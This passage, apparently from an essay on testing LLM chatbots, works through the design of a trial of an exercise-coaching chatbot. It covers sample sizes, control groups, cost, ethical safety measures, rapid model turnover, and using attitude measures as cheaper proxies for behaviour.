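The invented results also show how many people such a trial would need. If daily steps have an SD of 2,600, detecting the 500-step effect of speaking first would take about 850 people, and detecting the 300-step effect of responding to feelings would take about 2,360. Detecting the 400-step interaction would take about 5,300, because it is a difference between two differences and chance affects all four averages. Adjusting for people's earlier step counts could roughly halve these numbers.

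A fifth group with only the step counter and a leaflet would show whether any version was better than a simple alternative. Researchers could also ask people how much they liked the coach and intended to walk, and test whether those answers predicted step counts. Randomising individual prompts in the two versions that start conversations could show when a message works best.

### The case against asking for this everywhere

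Few research teams could afford such a trial. *Chatbot-Delivered Stage of Change–Tailored Web-Based Intervention to Promote Physical Activity*, the plan for a trial with older people in Hong Kong, explains why the trial would follow participants for six months instead of 12. The researchers expected a smaller effect and more dropouts with a longer follow-up, so they would have needed a much larger sample than they could fund.

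According to the same plan, people may behave differently while they wear an activity monitor. Thomas and colleagues point out that outside events such as the weather can obscure an effect on behaviour, and that it may be unfair to withhold a promising teaching method from some students. Random assignment addresses the first problem but not the second. Ethics would also limit the exercise trial, because even a coach that ignores feelings must respond properly if someone mentions suicide. All four versions would therefore need the same safety measures.

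Models may also change faster than researchers can test them. The exercise trial would take about six months, not counting recruitment and analysis, and companies could replace the LLM before the results appeared. This is a bigger problem for tests of products than for tests of features, such as having the chatbot speak first. If speaking first helps because people forget to walk, it should still help with next year's model. Researchers could check this by running the trial with two different LLMs.

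Attitudes and intentions are cheaper to measure than behaviour, and are sometimes good enough for comparing messages. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared results from 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message, such as changing its wording or evidence. The differences between messages were very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. This supports choosing between messages by measuring how much each one changes attitudes, but not by asking people which one seems persuasive.

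The petition experiments found no reliable match of this kind, but they compared whole conversations instead of single messages. Even when attitudes identify the better message, they don't show how many people will act on it.

A sensible compromise is to use quick attitude tests to discard weak designs, and save long behavioural trials for chatbots that many people will use or that could do serious harm. Companies could run those trials more cheaply than universities. The maker of an exercise app already has its users' step counts and can assign users to different versions at little extra cost, although it would also decide which results to publish.
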